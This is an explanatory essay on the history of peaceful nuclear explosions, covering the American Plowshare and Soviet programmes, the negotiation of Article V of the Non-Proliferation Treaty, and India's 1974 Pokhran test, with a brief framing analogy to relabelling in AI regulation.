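# Peaceful nuclear explosions, India's 1974 test and the risk of relabelling in AI rules

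## What is a peaceful nuclear explosion, and did any prove useful?

On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device beneath the Rajasthan desert and called the explosion peaceful. The label mattered legally because the plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor at Trombay that Canada had supplied and that ran with American heavy water, and India had accepted that help on a promise of peaceful use. If a nuclear explosion could count as peaceful, India could say that it had kept the promise. *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke, 2000) describes a storm of protest from around the world, with protesters rejecting the claimed purpose. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement, in force since 1970, under which most states renounce nuclear explosives and five keep them, so the dispute was about the terms under which India had obtained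 the reactor and the heavy water.

A peaceful nuclear explosion (PNE) is a nuclear explosion that the state carrying it out declares to serve a civilian purpose, such as excavation or gas extraction. Before India's 1974 test, the United States had set off such explosions since 1961 and the Soviet Union since 1965. In Article V of the NPT, the nuclear-weapon states, defined as those that had exploded a device before 1967, undertook to share any benefits. Whether PNEs had any benefits matters because an exception is easier to defend for something useful than for something people only hope will be useful. Proposals to ban the most dangerous AI systems while permitting "tools" raise a similar problem. They also invite relabelling, which means moving a prohibited thing into a permitted category by changing only its description.

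### From reactor fuel to an explosive

Natural uranium consists mainly of two isotopes, which are forms of the same element that differ in mass. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which is fissile, meaning that its nuclei split readily when neutrons strike them. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is not fissile. In a reactor, however, some uranium-238 nuclei capture a neutron and decay into plutonium-239, which is fissile and does not occur in natural ore.

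Most reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that they split uranium more easily. Ordinary water does this but also absorbs many of the neutrons, so a reactor that uses it needs fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent uranium-235. Heavy water, in which the heavier isotope deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen, absorbs so few neutrons that the reactor can run on natural uranium, and its owner needs no enrichment plant. Heavy-water reactors also produce plutonium well. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* lists the time fuel stays in the reactor as one sign that separates civil from military use. Operators generating electricity leave the fuel in, while those making plutonium for weapons remove it after two to six months, before heavier plutonium isotopes build up. Those isotopes make a device's yield uncertain and give off dangerous radiation.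 Plutonium counts as weapons-grade when at least 93 per cent of it is plutonium-239.

At that point the plutonium is still inside highly radioactive spent fuel. Reprocessing extracts it chemically, which is possible because plutonium and uranium are different elements. The two isotopes of uranium behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their tiny difference in mass.

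Five to eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for a simple device. The easiest design, which fires one piece of fissile material into another along a barrel, is too slow for plutonium, so a builder has to use implosion. The plutonium starts as a sphere that cannot sustain a chain reaction, surrounded by a layer that reflects neutrons back, a shell of heavy metal and, outermost, a hollow sphere of conventional explosive. The explosive goes off evenly on all sides, driving the metal inwards and squeezing the plutonium until it is dense enough for a runaway chain reaction. This process is the same whether the explosion is meant to destroy a city or break up rock. The energy released, called the yield, is measured in kilotons, each equal to the energy of a thousand tons of TNT.

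### Atoms for Peace and the idea of useful explosions

Governments spread reactor technology in the 1950s under a policy called Atoms for Peace, which followed President Eisenhower's speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. He proposed giving fissionable material to scientists and engineers for civilian use. The United States then pressed for a United Nations conference, which met in Geneva in August 1955 with more than 2,500 participants, and governments declassified a great deal of information about fission. The NPT put the same bargain into a treaty. States without nuclear weapons gave up the right to acquire them, and the nuclear-weapon states undertook to make civilian nuclear technology available under safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check whether nuclear material stays in its declared use.

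The idea of using nuclear explosives in industry is older than Eisenhower's speech, which NNSS (2023), the organisation responsible for the old Nevada Test Site, credits with introducing it. The passages of the speech that Nordyke quotes are more about nuclear material than explosions. Otto Frisch, a pioneer of fission research, suggested a scientific use for atomic explosions while the first bomb was still being built. In November 1949, weeks after the first Soviet test, the Soviet delegate Andrei Vishinsky falsely told the United Nations that his country was using atomic energy to blow up mountains and redirect rivers. In 1950, Fred Reines, a physicist at Los Alamos, considered uses involving canals, mining and icebergs, and concluded that radioactivity would keep such uses extremely limited.

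Hydrogen bombs revived the idea because they draw much of their energy from fusing cheap light elements, which promised a tenfold cut in both the cost and the radioactivity of a given blast. In 1964 the American Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued a price list that charged $350,000 for a 10-kiloton explosion and $600,000 for one of 2 megatons. The larger explosion released 200 times the energy for less than twice the price, or about 30 cents for the equivalent of a ton of TNT.

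Planners wanted to use nuclear explosions for excavation and for work deep underground. A charge buried at moderate depth throws out the rock above it and leaves a crater. A row of such charges leaves a ditch, which might become a canal, a harbour or a railway cutting. A much deeper explosion stays underground and opens a cavity. The roof then falls in, leaving a tall column of broken rock, called a "chimney", through which trapped gas or oil can flow. In thick salt the cavity may stay open, and operators can use it for storage.

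### The American programme

The AEC approved its programme, Plowshare, in June 1957 and announced it a year later. Peaceful and military devices were so similar that the commission could not declassify the peaceful designs without exposing the military ones, so it decided to run the whole programme at the Secret level. In September 1958 the chief Soviet delegate at a Geneva conference, Vasily Emelyanov, denounced Plowshare as a cover for continuing bomb tests.

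The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program* lists 27 tests between December 1961 and May 1973, with 35 detonations in all. It classes 15 of the tests as device development, or work to improve the explosives (Nordyke counts 16). The other 12 tried out an effect or a use, six by making or trying to make craters and six by contained explosions.

The largest crater came from Sedan, a 104-kiloton shot in the Nevada desert on 6 July 1962, which dug a hole 390 metres across and nearly 98 metres deep. No excavation project followed. Plans for a harbour on the Alaskan coast, at one stage with a 200-kiloton charge and four of 20 kilotons, ended in 1962. A plan for a harbour in north-western Australia was dropped in 1969 because the economic case was too weak. The main goal was a sea-level canal to replace the one at Panama. A presidential commission studied it for five years and advised in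 December 1970 that no decision on the canal should count on nuclear excavation being ready. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was also an obstacle, because it forbade any explosion that sent radioactive debris across a border. During ratification, the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told the Senate that no one could dig a canal through a small country without renegotiating the treaty.

Gas stimulation got further because gas companies were willing to pay part of the bill. It was meant to free gas from rock so tight that ordinary wells produced little. In the first trial, Gasbuggy, on 10 December 1967, the AEC and the El Paso Natural Gas Company set off 29 kilotons at a depth of 1,292 metres in New Mexico. The explosion made a chimney 102 metres high and 49 metres wide, and the method worked in the narrow sense that production rose to six to eight times that of conventional wells nearby.

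The gas was radioactive because a nuclear explosion produces tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and some of it ends up in the natural gas, which is largely hydrogen bound to carbon. The first gas from Gasbuggy contained 0.7 microcuries per litre. Nordyke cites an estimate that cooking in an unvented kitchen with gas at 0.01 microcuries per litre would add 1.3 millirem a year, less than 1 per cent of natural background radiation. In proportion, the first Gasbuggy gas, burnt undiluted, would have added about 90 millirem a year, a sizeable share of the background dose. Engineers then reduced the concentration to 0.175 microcuries per litre in the Rulison shot of 1969 and to about 0.03 in Rio Blanco, where they fired three specially designed 33-kiloton charges in one hole in May 1973.

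That was a technical success, but it did not save the programme. Nordyke gives two reasons. Americans would not accept any added radioactivity in a product, however slight, and a commercial gas industry on this model would have had to set off explosions in hundreds of wells over several decades. By 1974 the three gas trials had cost about $82 million, and the Department of Energy reports an estimate that 25 years of production would recover only 15 to 40 per cent of that, roughly $12 million to $33 million. Meanwhile, companies were learning to crack rock by pumping in fluid under pressure. After Gasbuggy, the government had also raised industrial sponsors' share of field costs from half to 90 per cent, which put off further sponsors.

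The department dates the end of Plowshare to June 1975, and Nordyke dates it to 1977. According to the *Summary of U. S. PNE experience*, a technical review, the tests established that gas stimulation was feasible but left its economics uncertain, and they did not establish that large-scale excavation was either feasible or economical. Historians put more weight on politics. In a review of Kaufman's *Project Plowshare*, a history of the programme, Jacob Darwin Hamblin identifies the test ban as the greatest hindrance, followed by cost overruns and a collapse of public confidence in the AEC. These explanations seem compatible, because Plowshare never found a use profitable enough to survive much public suspicion.

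### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union denounced Plowshare in 1958 but ran its own, far larger programme from January 1965 to September 1988. It carried out 122 explosions with 128 devices, with yields from 0.01 to 140 kilotons, most of them between 2 and 20. Nordyke, who worked at Livermore, the laboratory that had championed Plowshare, compiled the fullest account in English. Much of his evidence on results and contamination comes from Russia's atomic energy ministry, the successor to the body that built the devices, so the favourable figures deserve some caution.

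| Declared purpose | Explosions | Result, as Nordyke reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic sounding of the Earth's crust | 39 | Profiles to depths of 200–300 km |
| Storage cavities in salt | 25 | Over 800,000 m³ of capacity; water entered 6 of 23 cavities in the main projects |
| Oil and gas stimulation | 21 | Higher output at most sites with published results; contamination at one oilfield |
| Making heavy elements | 13 | Little hope of matching reactors in quantity |
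| Excavation and dams | 10 | One reservoir pair in use; canal plan abandoned |
| Closing runaway gas wells | 5 | Four closed, one attempt failed |
| Deep disposal of industrial waste | 2 | Worked for many years; no further sites |
| Breaking ore | 2 | Ore broken and partly removed; no further use |
| Other | 5 | Experiments with cavities, seismic signals and mine gas |

The first shot, Chagan, was the most ambitious excavation. On 15 January 1965 Soviet engineers detonated a 140-kiloton device 178 metres beneath a dry riverbed in Kazakhstan, so that the rim of the crater would dam the spring flood. The crater was 408 metres across and 100 metres deep. It held 6.4 million cubic metres of meltwater, and another 10 million collected behind the rim. The earthwork did what its designers intended, and herders were still watering cattle there when Nordyke wrote.

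But about a fifth of the radioactive products escaped into the air. Several days later the dose rate on the rim was some 20 to 30 roentgens an hour, enough to endanger anyone who stayed for a working day. By the 1990s it had fallen to a few milliroentgens an hour, still more than a hundred times the natural level, though the ground beyond a strip of 100 to 150 metres was back to normal. American and Japanese monitors detected the debris over Japan, and the United States asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the 1963 treaty. The Soviet Union replied that the explosion was deep underground and the leakage insignificant.

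Soviet planners said they wanted more than 50 such reservoirs but built none. Their larger scheme was a canal to carry water from the Pechora river, in the north, towards the Caspian Sea. Several hundred nuclear charges would cut its central 65 kilometres at an estimated half to a third of the normal cost. In a trial in February 1971, three 15-kiloton charges in waterlogged ground produced a trench 700 metres long, but its sides slumped until it was only 10 to 15 metres deep. Sweden and the United States detected the fallout and protested. By the mid-1980s Soviet officials had largely dropped the canal, partly over fears about how diverting Arctic water would affect the climate.

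The best case for the exception is the use of nuclear explosions to seal runaway gas wells. In December 1963 drillers lost control of a well at Urtabulak in Uzbekistan. It burned for almost three years, wasting more than 12 million cubic metres of gas a day, enough for a city the size of St Petersburg. After attempts to cap it failed, engineers drilled a slanting hole to within about 35 metres of the well, lowered a 30-kiloton device to a clay layer about 1,500 metres down, and fired it on 30 September 1966. The shock squeezed the well shut, and the flame went out 23 seconds later. Engineers closed three more wells the same way by 1972. A fifth attempt, in 1981, failed, perhaps because the engineers did not know exactly where the well ran. Nordyke allows that American firms might have closed the four wells with conventional methods, but the explosions still solved a serious problem that the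 people on site had been unable to solve.

The seismic work was arguably useful too. Geologists set off charges hundreds of kilometres apart along lines of up to 4,000 kilometres and recorded the waves on portable instruments, which let them see far below the 35 kilometres or so that ordinary surveys reached. The atomic ministry claims the data confirmed about twenty gas deposits. One shot, in Siberia in August 1978, vented through a seal that had failed in thawed permafrost, and measurable radioactivity travelled more than 150 kilometres.

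The storage and oil recovery projects look worse over time. Salt cavities were a cheap way to store gas condensate, a liquid fuel that needs expensive steel tanks because it contains so much corrosive hydrogen sulphide. But when groundwater gets in, it dissolves the salt that holds the radioactive residue. At the large Astrakhan field, six empty cavities shrank by up to 40 per cent, and five of them flooded. At an oilfield near Perm, two explosions in 1969 raised output by perhaps half. The Russian academician A. Yanshin later wrote that caesium and strontium had begun to appear in nearby wells by 1978 and had spread to about 65 of them within a decade, and the ministry confirms that the region's refineries will not take the oil. According to an abstract of an earlier revision of Nordyke's review, *The Soviet program for peaceful uses of nuclear explosions*, seismic sounding and oil stimulation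 had an apparent net benefit at minimal public risk. The results near Perm make that hard to accept without qualification for oil stimulation.

Some of the declared purposes are in doubt. In December 1969 and December 1970 the Soviet programme fired three shots of 31, 84 and 75 kilotons on the Mangyshlak plateau, east of the Caspian, officially to learn whether sinking ground could form reservoirs. Two craters formed, each able to hold over 500,000 cubic metres, but there is no record of anyone trying to fill them. Newspapers in the early 1990s reported, without confirmation, that the military had been looking for a site to test megaton warheads. Nordyke finds the story consistent with the history of Soviet weapons testing, since both superpowers needed such a site in those years. An outside observer in 1970 could not have determined the purpose from the explosions alone, because a reservoir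 experiment and a trial of a weapons test site would have looked the same. According to *Nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes*, a Livermore report from the 1980s, the American position was that any peaceful explosion could advance weapons research and that a complete test ban would have to cover them all.

By then the exception had covered a few explosions with real benefits and a larger number of experiments that nobody repeated. India's declared interest was narrower than either superpower's. In the early 1970s its delegates to technical meetings at the International Atomic Energy Agency spoke of using explosions to mine non-ferrous metals, especially copper, but there was almost no evidence for that use. The Kennecott Copper Corporation had proposed a trial in Arizona with the AEC in 1967, then dropped it because of the copper price and a lack of funds. The Soviet Union had fired one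 mining shot, 2.1 kilotons under a phosphate deposit on the Kola Peninsula in September 1972. It repeated the experiment there once, in 1984, and ten years later there was still no road to take the ore to the refinery.

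## What did Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promise?

Article V of the NPT promised that a country without nuclear weapons that joined the treaty could ask a nuclear-weapon state to carry out a peaceful nuclear explosion for it at a low price, for example to break up copper ore. In exchange, the country gave up any right to make or own nuclear explosives. India never joined the treaty, so it had no claim to this arrangement and did not use it for its 1974 test. But Article V shows the terms on which most of the world gave up this right, which India kept. Indian diplomats argued against those terms while other governments were still drafting them.

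### What Articles I and II ban

Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", or control of them, to anyone. It also forbids them from helping a non-nuclear-weapon state make such devices. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states agree not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek help in making them.

The words "other nuclear explosive devices" bring peaceful explosions under the ban. In *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Shaker (1980) traced the phrase through the negotiating record and found that it meant explosives for jobs such as digging canals and building dams. Mohamed Shaker was in the Egyptian delegation at Geneva while the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee negotiated the treaty, and his history is the fullest guide to how Article V came about.

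The treaty defines neither "nuclear weapons" nor "other nuclear explosive devices", and a ban on "nuclear weapons" alone could have left a loophole for peaceful explosions. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1954, for instance, defines an atomic weapon by the device's principal purpose, so a device built to dig a canal is arguably not a weapon under that definition. This is a purpose-based rule, which permits or bans a thing according to what it is said to be for. Adding "other nuclear explosive devices" made the NPT's ban a device-based rule, which depends on what a thing is or can do, whatever its stated purpose. A non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty that exploded a nuclear device would therefore break Article II even if it called the explosion peaceful.

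The definition of a nuclear-weapon state likewise covers any state that set off a nuclear explosive device of any kind before the 1967 cut-off. A state that exploded its first device later counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, whatever it calls the device, and could join the treaty only by giving up nuclear explosives.

The argument for such a broad ban was technical. In August 1966 the American delegation told the Geneva committee that no state could learn to set off peaceful nuclear explosions without also learning to set off weapons. Nearly everyone accepted this. According to Goldschmidt's *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed on it from the end of that year. Japan and Italy asked only that the ban lapse if someone invented a peaceful explosive that could not serve as a weapon, which Shaker doubted would ever happen.

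Negotiators had faced this problem with the 1963 test ban. An American draft would have permitted peaceful explosions under controls, but the Soviet Union rejected the controls, so the final text banned both weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion" in the environments it covered.

Goldschmidt, who chaired the board of governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), wrote that the NPT forbade most states one of the peaceful uses of fission for the first time, whereas earlier supply contracts had ruled out military use but not peaceful explosions. The United States rejected that reading of its own contracts with India. If Goldschmidt was right, the treaty closed a gap that remained in the older contracts, but India was bound only by those contracts.

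### How compensation entered the treaty

The first American and Soviet drafts, of August and September 1965, did not mention peaceful explosions. The two governments were then arguing about whether NATO could share control of nuclear weapons, and they settled that only at the end of 1966. By then the Americans had proposed to ban peaceful devices along with weapons. Both superpowers were spending heavily on peaceful explosions and had widely publicised their possible advantages, yet they were asking other states to renounce such explosions. In Goldschmidt's view, this compelled them to offer a share of the benefits.

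The United States set out its terms at Geneva on 21 March 1967. If peaceful explosions proved feasible, the nuclear-weapon states should carry them out for others and keep the devices under their own control. States could apply through an international body on which non-nuclear-weapon states had seats. The price should be low and exclude the cost of research and development. There should be full consultation on any change to the 1963 test ban that a project needed, and on the procedures for running the scheme.

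Both superpowers wanted a separate agreement on sharing the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, and their identical drafts of August 1967 covered the subject in only one paragraph of the preamble. Most of the committee wanted a firmer commitment. On 19 September 1967, Mexico submitted an article that put the duty to share the benefits on the nuclear-weapon states. Britain objected that it might then have to develop an explosives industry that it neither wanted nor could afford. The superpowers' drafts of January 1968 included an Article V, but they spread the duty over all the parties and required them only "to co-operate".

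Mexico pressed for changes again when the United Nations General Assembly took up the text that spring. The final version obliges each party to "take appropriate measures to ensure" that the benefits become available. It adds a requirement for international observation and a promise that negotiations on the details would start as soon as possible. The Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968.

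### The terms of the offer

Article V covers "potential benefits from any peaceful applications of nuclear explosions". It does not mention handing over explosives, and the words "in accordance with this Treaty" rule out any such transfer, because Article I forbids it. A supplier could still provide the benefits by selling the explosion as a service. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, told the Senate that the supplier would build the device, take it to the site, put it in place, arm it and fire it, after a technical review of health and safety. The customer would do the local preparation and pay the bill. It would end up with a cavity, a crater or a column of broken rock, but would receive neither the device nor the knowledge to build one.

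The duty was weaker than it sounds. American officials held that it covered only developed applications sold commercially and did not oblige them to carry out experiments abroad. In 1970 the AEC told Congress that the article set no timetable or level of effort. If no application became practical, no one would have to provide anything. Shaker reads the article more broadly, noting that its vague wording could also cover exchanges of scientific information. The United States did tell Nigeria that it was ready to share its knowledge of applications, but not of device design.

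Article V promises the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions to non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty "on a non-discriminatory basis". The American and Soviet delegates said that devices would not be scarce once the technology worked. The Americans added that foreign customers would pay no more than domestic ones and that no one would use the service for political bargaining. South Africa wanted such assurances because it had seen other international bodies deny members their rights on political grounds.

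The article includes nothing about what non-parties could expect. In February 1969 Senator Fulbright asked Seaborg whether it was odd to plan to dig a harbour with nuclear explosives in Australia, which had not yet signed. Seaborg replied that the harbour was a research project for the AEC's own programme, replacing an experiment it would otherwise have done elsewhere. As he described it, the project fell outside Article V.

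Article V required the price of the explosive device to be "as low as possible" and to exclude research and development. Shaker cites an estimate from a superpower of $350,000 per megaton, compared with about $50 million if the buyer had to pay the whole cost of development. The customer would still pay for the nuclear material, the manufacture and the firing. The saving mattered less than these figures suggest, because explosives were a small part of the cost of most projects. A 1965 estimate for the sea-level canal in Panama put explosives and firing at roughly 15 per cent of the total. Sweden was uneasy because an American gas company and two European explosives makers had formed a joint company to sell nuclear explosion services. Its delegate remarked that a profit motive was hard to reconcile with a promise of cheap technical help.

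Observers had to make sure that the device stayed with its owner and that the explosion served its declared purpose. These aims conflict because the surest way to find out whether an explosion is secretly a weapons test is to examine the device's design, which the treaty is meant to keep from spreading. One suggestion was for suppliers to publish a device's effects instead of its design, such as how much earth it would move or how large a cavity it would make. A supplier that could state the effects in advance had probably tested the device already, and so had less to learn from firing it again.

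In June 1972 the IAEA's board adopted guidelines under which observers were to watch the nuclear device around the clock from its arrival in the customer's country. The supplier was to keep custody of the device and let only its own authorised nationals see the design documents.

The guidelines applied only to explosions in non-nuclear-weapon states. In February 1968, Sweden had proposed that every peaceful explosion, including those the superpowers carried out at home, should need an international licence once a complete ban on weapon tests existed. Both superpowers declined, saying that the parties could amend the treaty later. So nobody outside the Soviet Union could check the declared purpose of explosions like those at Mangyshlak.

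A state could apply for a peaceful nuclear explosion through "an appropriate international body", under a special agreement still to be negotiated, or deal directly with a supplier. Sweden wanted to delete the direct route because private deals might hide military co-operation, but Australia insisted on keeping it. Mexico wanted the international body so that non-nuclear-weapon states would not depend on the goodwill of the nuclear powers.

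### India's case against the bargain

India and Brazil led the small group of states that refused to give up peaceful devices. According to Shaker, neither denied that these devices used the same technology as weapons, but both disputed that this was a reason for them, and not for the five nuclear powers, to do without it.

The strongest part of the case is about consistency. If every peaceful device is also a weapon, then every peaceful explosion is also a weapons test, including the American and Soviet ones. Yet the treaty did not restrict those, even though neither superpower had shown that its explosions were worth the risk. In 1968 India preferred a complete ban on nuclear explosions, with a separate international agreement permitting peaceful ones as supervised exceptions, which would have treated all countries alike.

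India also objected to giving up the right to make its own peaceful nuclear devices. In June 1967 its delegate at Geneva said that Switzerland does not make cars but would not therefore renounce the right to make them. He said India would much rather import peaceful nuclear devices, provided this was its own decision and not the result of a prohibition.

In May 1968, India's delegate told the General Assembly that the draft, which then mentioned only co-operation, contained no binding commitment to provide anything. The final wording was firmer, but the suppliers still decided when an application of nuclear explosions was ready for sale. India and Brazil also feared that states which could only buy explosions would fall further behind the states that sold them.

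Brazil's delegate also argued that nuclear research would at some stage have to include explosions. He said the ban would not reliably stop proliferation, because a country could make weapons without ever setting off a peaceful explosion. He added that a country that had mastered peaceful explosions would still be several steps short of a weapon. Brazil proposed amendments along these lines, and India was the only other member of the committee to sympathise with them.

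These arguments seem to me to differ a good deal in strength.

The argument about consistency is good, but it supports a ban on everyone, not a right for more states to build devices. The Brazilian argument about the remaining steps is weak because neighbours cannot see how many steps remain. Shaker similarly objects that rivals would find it hard to believe the devices were only for peaceful use, that some might build their own in response, and that any state that wanted weapons could use the peaceful label as a pretext. He nonetheless thinks that India and Brazil genuinely wanted to keep an economic option open. He also quotes a writer who thought domestic explosions would bring India much of the prestige China had gained from its weapons, at far lower cost and without the stigma.

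India abstained when the General Assembly voted on the treaty in June 1968 and never signed it, so Article II did not bind India. In 1972 its defence minister, Jagjivan Ram, told parliament that Indian scientists were studying underground explosions for peaceful purposes.

### The American idea of offering India a service

That same year an American government study of India's nuclear plans proposed that Washington consider offering India peaceful explosion services. The reasoning was presumably that if an American crew could provide explosions for mining, India would have no civilian reason to build a device. Such an offer would have fallen outside Article V, which covers only parties to the treaty, but it need not have breached Article I so long as the device stayed under American control.

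The State Department did not like the idea. Joseph Sisco, who ran its bureau for the Near East and South Asia, advised the Deputy Secretary to call it "not a promising idea" at a meeting on 4 October, since the Indians were very unlikely to accept (Sisco, 1972, *SRG Meeting on Indian Nuclear Developments*). He did not explain why in the memorandum, though he mentioned that poor relations with India were limiting what Washington could do directly. India's stated objections also suggest that it would have refused. An American service would have broken up ore for India, but would not have given it the technical knowledge or the independence that its delegates had been defending since 1966.

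The offer might still have been worth making. India had said in 1967 that it would rather import devices, and refusing the offer would have cast doubt on that statement, although poor relations would have given India another reason to refuse.

### What became of the promise

Work on Article V continued after India's test. In January 1975 the IAEA set up a unit for peaceful nuclear explosions to collect information, handle requests and compare their costs with those of other methods. That month India presented the results of its 1974 explosion to an IAEA technical panel.

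At their first review conference that May, the parties to the NPT named the IAEA as the international body that Article V had left unnamed. They also agreed that non-parties could receive explosion services from the nuclear-weapon states, under the same observation, and called it imperative that this not spread the ability to make nuclear explosives. Shaker thinks the suppliers hoped the offer would dissuade some states from building their own explosives. India rejected the conference's position, arguing that confining peaceful explosions to the framework of Article V would give the nuclear-weapon states a permanent monopoly.

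Eight states, including Mexico, Nigeria and Yugoslavia, used the conference to press for talks on the special agreement Article V had promised. The three nuclear-weapon states in the treaty and their allies wanted to leave the matter to the IAEA. In June 1975 the agency's board set up an advisory group, in which 41 states took part. It met five times between September 1975 and August 1977 and produced a list of principles and four possible legal forms, from a single treaty covering all projects to a non-treaty memorandum. The board decided to keep the subject under review. The group never met again, and no government negotiated the agreement.

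The IAEA visited the site of only one proposed project. Egypt was considering a channel to carry Mediterranean water into the Qattara Depression, a low-lying desert area about 170 kilometres from Alexandria, and generate electricity from the drop. A West German firm was studying whether nuclear explosions could dig the channel. In the spring of 1976 an IAEA mission inspected the site at Egypt's invitation and completed a preliminary screening. According to the IAEA's *Activities of the International Atomic Energy Agency Relevant to Article V* (1995), the mission led to no request for services, and the agency received no other requests, even for information. But Shaker records an earlier enquiry from Madagascar, which asked in 1971 about blasting a rock out of a harbour. Four nuclear powers offered experts, but nothing came of it.

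Goldschmidt called the clause a dead letter in 1980. He blamed the end of American civil tests in 1973, India's explosion, and the silence that followed the earlier publicity. Shaker, writing the same year, still hoped that the technology would mature, but he conceded that states which renounced nuclear explosives had given up little that was within their reach. The record supports that judgement. The countries that had strongly wanted the promise in 1968 hardly tried to use it, and the suppliers never had to refuse a customer, so nobody learned whether they would have kept it.

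In 1985 the third review conference recorded that the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions "have not been demonstrated". Governments expressed the same view in 1990. By 1995 the IAEA's work under Article V consisted of collecting and circulating literature on the subject.

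## What did India explode in 1974, and was it a bomb?

India exploded a plutonium device of the same basic kind as the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. India could not have used it as a weapon in a war, since nobody had adapted it for an aircraft or a missile, and the Indian government made no basic decision to produce nuclear weapons until the 1980s. Whether it was a bomb therefore depends on whether the word refers to what the device was or to what its makers wanted it for. The evidence about the device is fairly good, but the evidence about intentions is thinner, partly because the planners avoided putting decisions on paper.

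### From a speech in 1964 to a shaft in the desert

On 4 October 1964 Homi Bhabha, the physicist who built up India's nuclear programme, said that India could make an atomic bomb within 18 months of deciding to. China tested its first bomb less than two weeks later. The prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, opposed an Indian bomb, but Bhabha persuaded him that nuclear explosives could do engineering work. On 27 November Shastri told parliament about devices that could make "big tunnels" and clear away mountains. Abraham and Ramana, two scholars critical of India's nuclear programme, wrote in the Indian magazine Frontline fifty years after the 1974 test that Shastri had essentially approved work towards a peaceful explosion. At that stage the work was theoretical.

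In February 1965 Bhabha went to Washington to propose co-operation with Plowshare. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Indian Nuclear Program* (2018), he told Under Secretary of State George Ball that India could produce a device in 18 months alone, or in six with an American blueprint. The United States declined. The request does not prove a military aim. A government that only wanted to move earth had no need of a blueprint, but India said openly that it also wanted to master the technology.

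Shastri and Bhabha both died in January 1966. Indira Gandhi became prime minister, and Vikram Sarabhai took over the Atomic Energy Commission. Sarabhai doubted the value of a test and, according to Frontline's *1974*, asked what the point was if India had no means of delivering a weapon. Some work continued. *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006), a collection of declassified documents, summarises an April 1966 CIA article on reports that Indian scientists were doing limited research so that they could build a weapon faster once the government decided to have one.

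George Perkovich, who wrote *India's Nuclear Bomb*, a history of the programme, could only conjecture when that decision came. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) quotes his estimate that the leadership supported a nuclear explosive in principle by late 1971, scientists began concentrated work on the main components in spring 1972, and Gandhi approved the final preparations that September. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India's Nuclear Weapons Program*, an online reference work, dates her approval to 7 September 1972, when she gave it orally while touring the research centre at Trombay.

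Raja Ramanna, the centre's director, led a team of about 75 scientists and engineers. The army dug the shaft at Pokhran in the Rajasthan desert. Ramanna later said in a documentary that the planners had kept their decisions off paper to prevent leaks.

According to The Wire's summary of his autobiography, Ramanna wrote that Gandhi gave the final go-ahead in early 1974 over the objections of two of her closest advisers, P. N. Haksar and D. P. Dhar, who worried about the economy and the political fallout. He wrote that she decided "India required such a demonstration". R. Chidambaram, who worked on the device and later chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, also remembered opposition in the prime minister's office. In WebJosh's *Indian economy took off post nuclear tests*, apparently a reposted press report, he recalls that Gandhi gave permission when the device was already in the shaft. If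 both accounts are right, the decision was not final until very late.

### The device and its yield

The device exploded at about 8.05 am on 18 May 1974, some 330 feet (100 metres) underground. It weighed about 3,000 pounds (1,400 kilograms) and worked by implosion. *The Peaceful Explosion*, a short online history, describes the design as similar to the Nagasaki bomb's but simpler.

India put the yield at 10 to 15 kilotons, the figure the Pakistani newspaper Dawn gave in its report of the test. Later estimates are lower, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History gives 8 kilotons. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia and so a weak source, the physicist P. K. Iyengar conceded that the official figure was exaggerated. The figures it attributes to him are not quite consistent: a yield of 8 to 10 kilotons, a design yield of 10, and a result of 8 "exactly as predicted".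 Similarly, in 1998 Indian officials claimed 45 kilotons for a new series of tests, while independent estimates were closer to 16.

The lower figure casts some doubt on the officials' candour, but it is not evidence of the test's purpose. Most Soviet peaceful explosions had yields between 2 and 20 kilotons, a range that includes both 8 and 12.

For its yield, India's device was buried at roughly the depth of an excavation experiment. Engineers compare explosions of different sizes by dividing the depth in metres by the cube root of the yield in kilotons. The result for the Indian shot is between 41 and 50, depending on the yield estimate. The figure is 34 for Chagan, the Soviet explosion that made a reservoir, and about 420 for Gasbuggy, the American gas experiment. Milo Nordyke, the Livermore physicist, analysed the test eleven days later, and his findings also fitted the official account.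 Starting from the Indian figures for depth and yield, he inferred from the size of the crater and the lack of escaping gas that the surrounding rock was hard and dry, the kind that a peaceful explosion might excavate.

This is the best physical evidence in India's favour, but it is not very strong. Nordyke had to accept the yield without verifying it, and a smaller explosion would change what he could infer about the rock from the crater. A shallow shaft also suits anyone working quickly or in secret. American analysts estimated in 1972 that drilling a vertical hole for a test would probably take more than a year.

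### Would a peaceful device look different?

India's critics held that no one can tell a peaceful nuclear explosive from a weapon, which is true of a first device but less true of later ones. In an August 1972 estimate, which Sisco attached to his memorandum advising against offering India an explosion service, American intelligence analysts saw no technical distinction between "a simple nuclear device" for military use and one for peaceful use. The word "simple" matters because engineers who went further did build specialised devices.

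A device for excavation would draw most of its energy from fusion and little from fission, to release as little radioactivity as possible, since nobody can work beside a canal with a dose rate like the one on the rim at Chagan. For gas work, the designer would instead try to limit tritium, as the Americans did for Rio Blanco, and would need a device narrow enough to fit down a drilled hole. Weight and fragility would matter little. A weapon, by contrast, must be light for its yield, keep for years in storage, survive a flight and go off only when someone intends it to.

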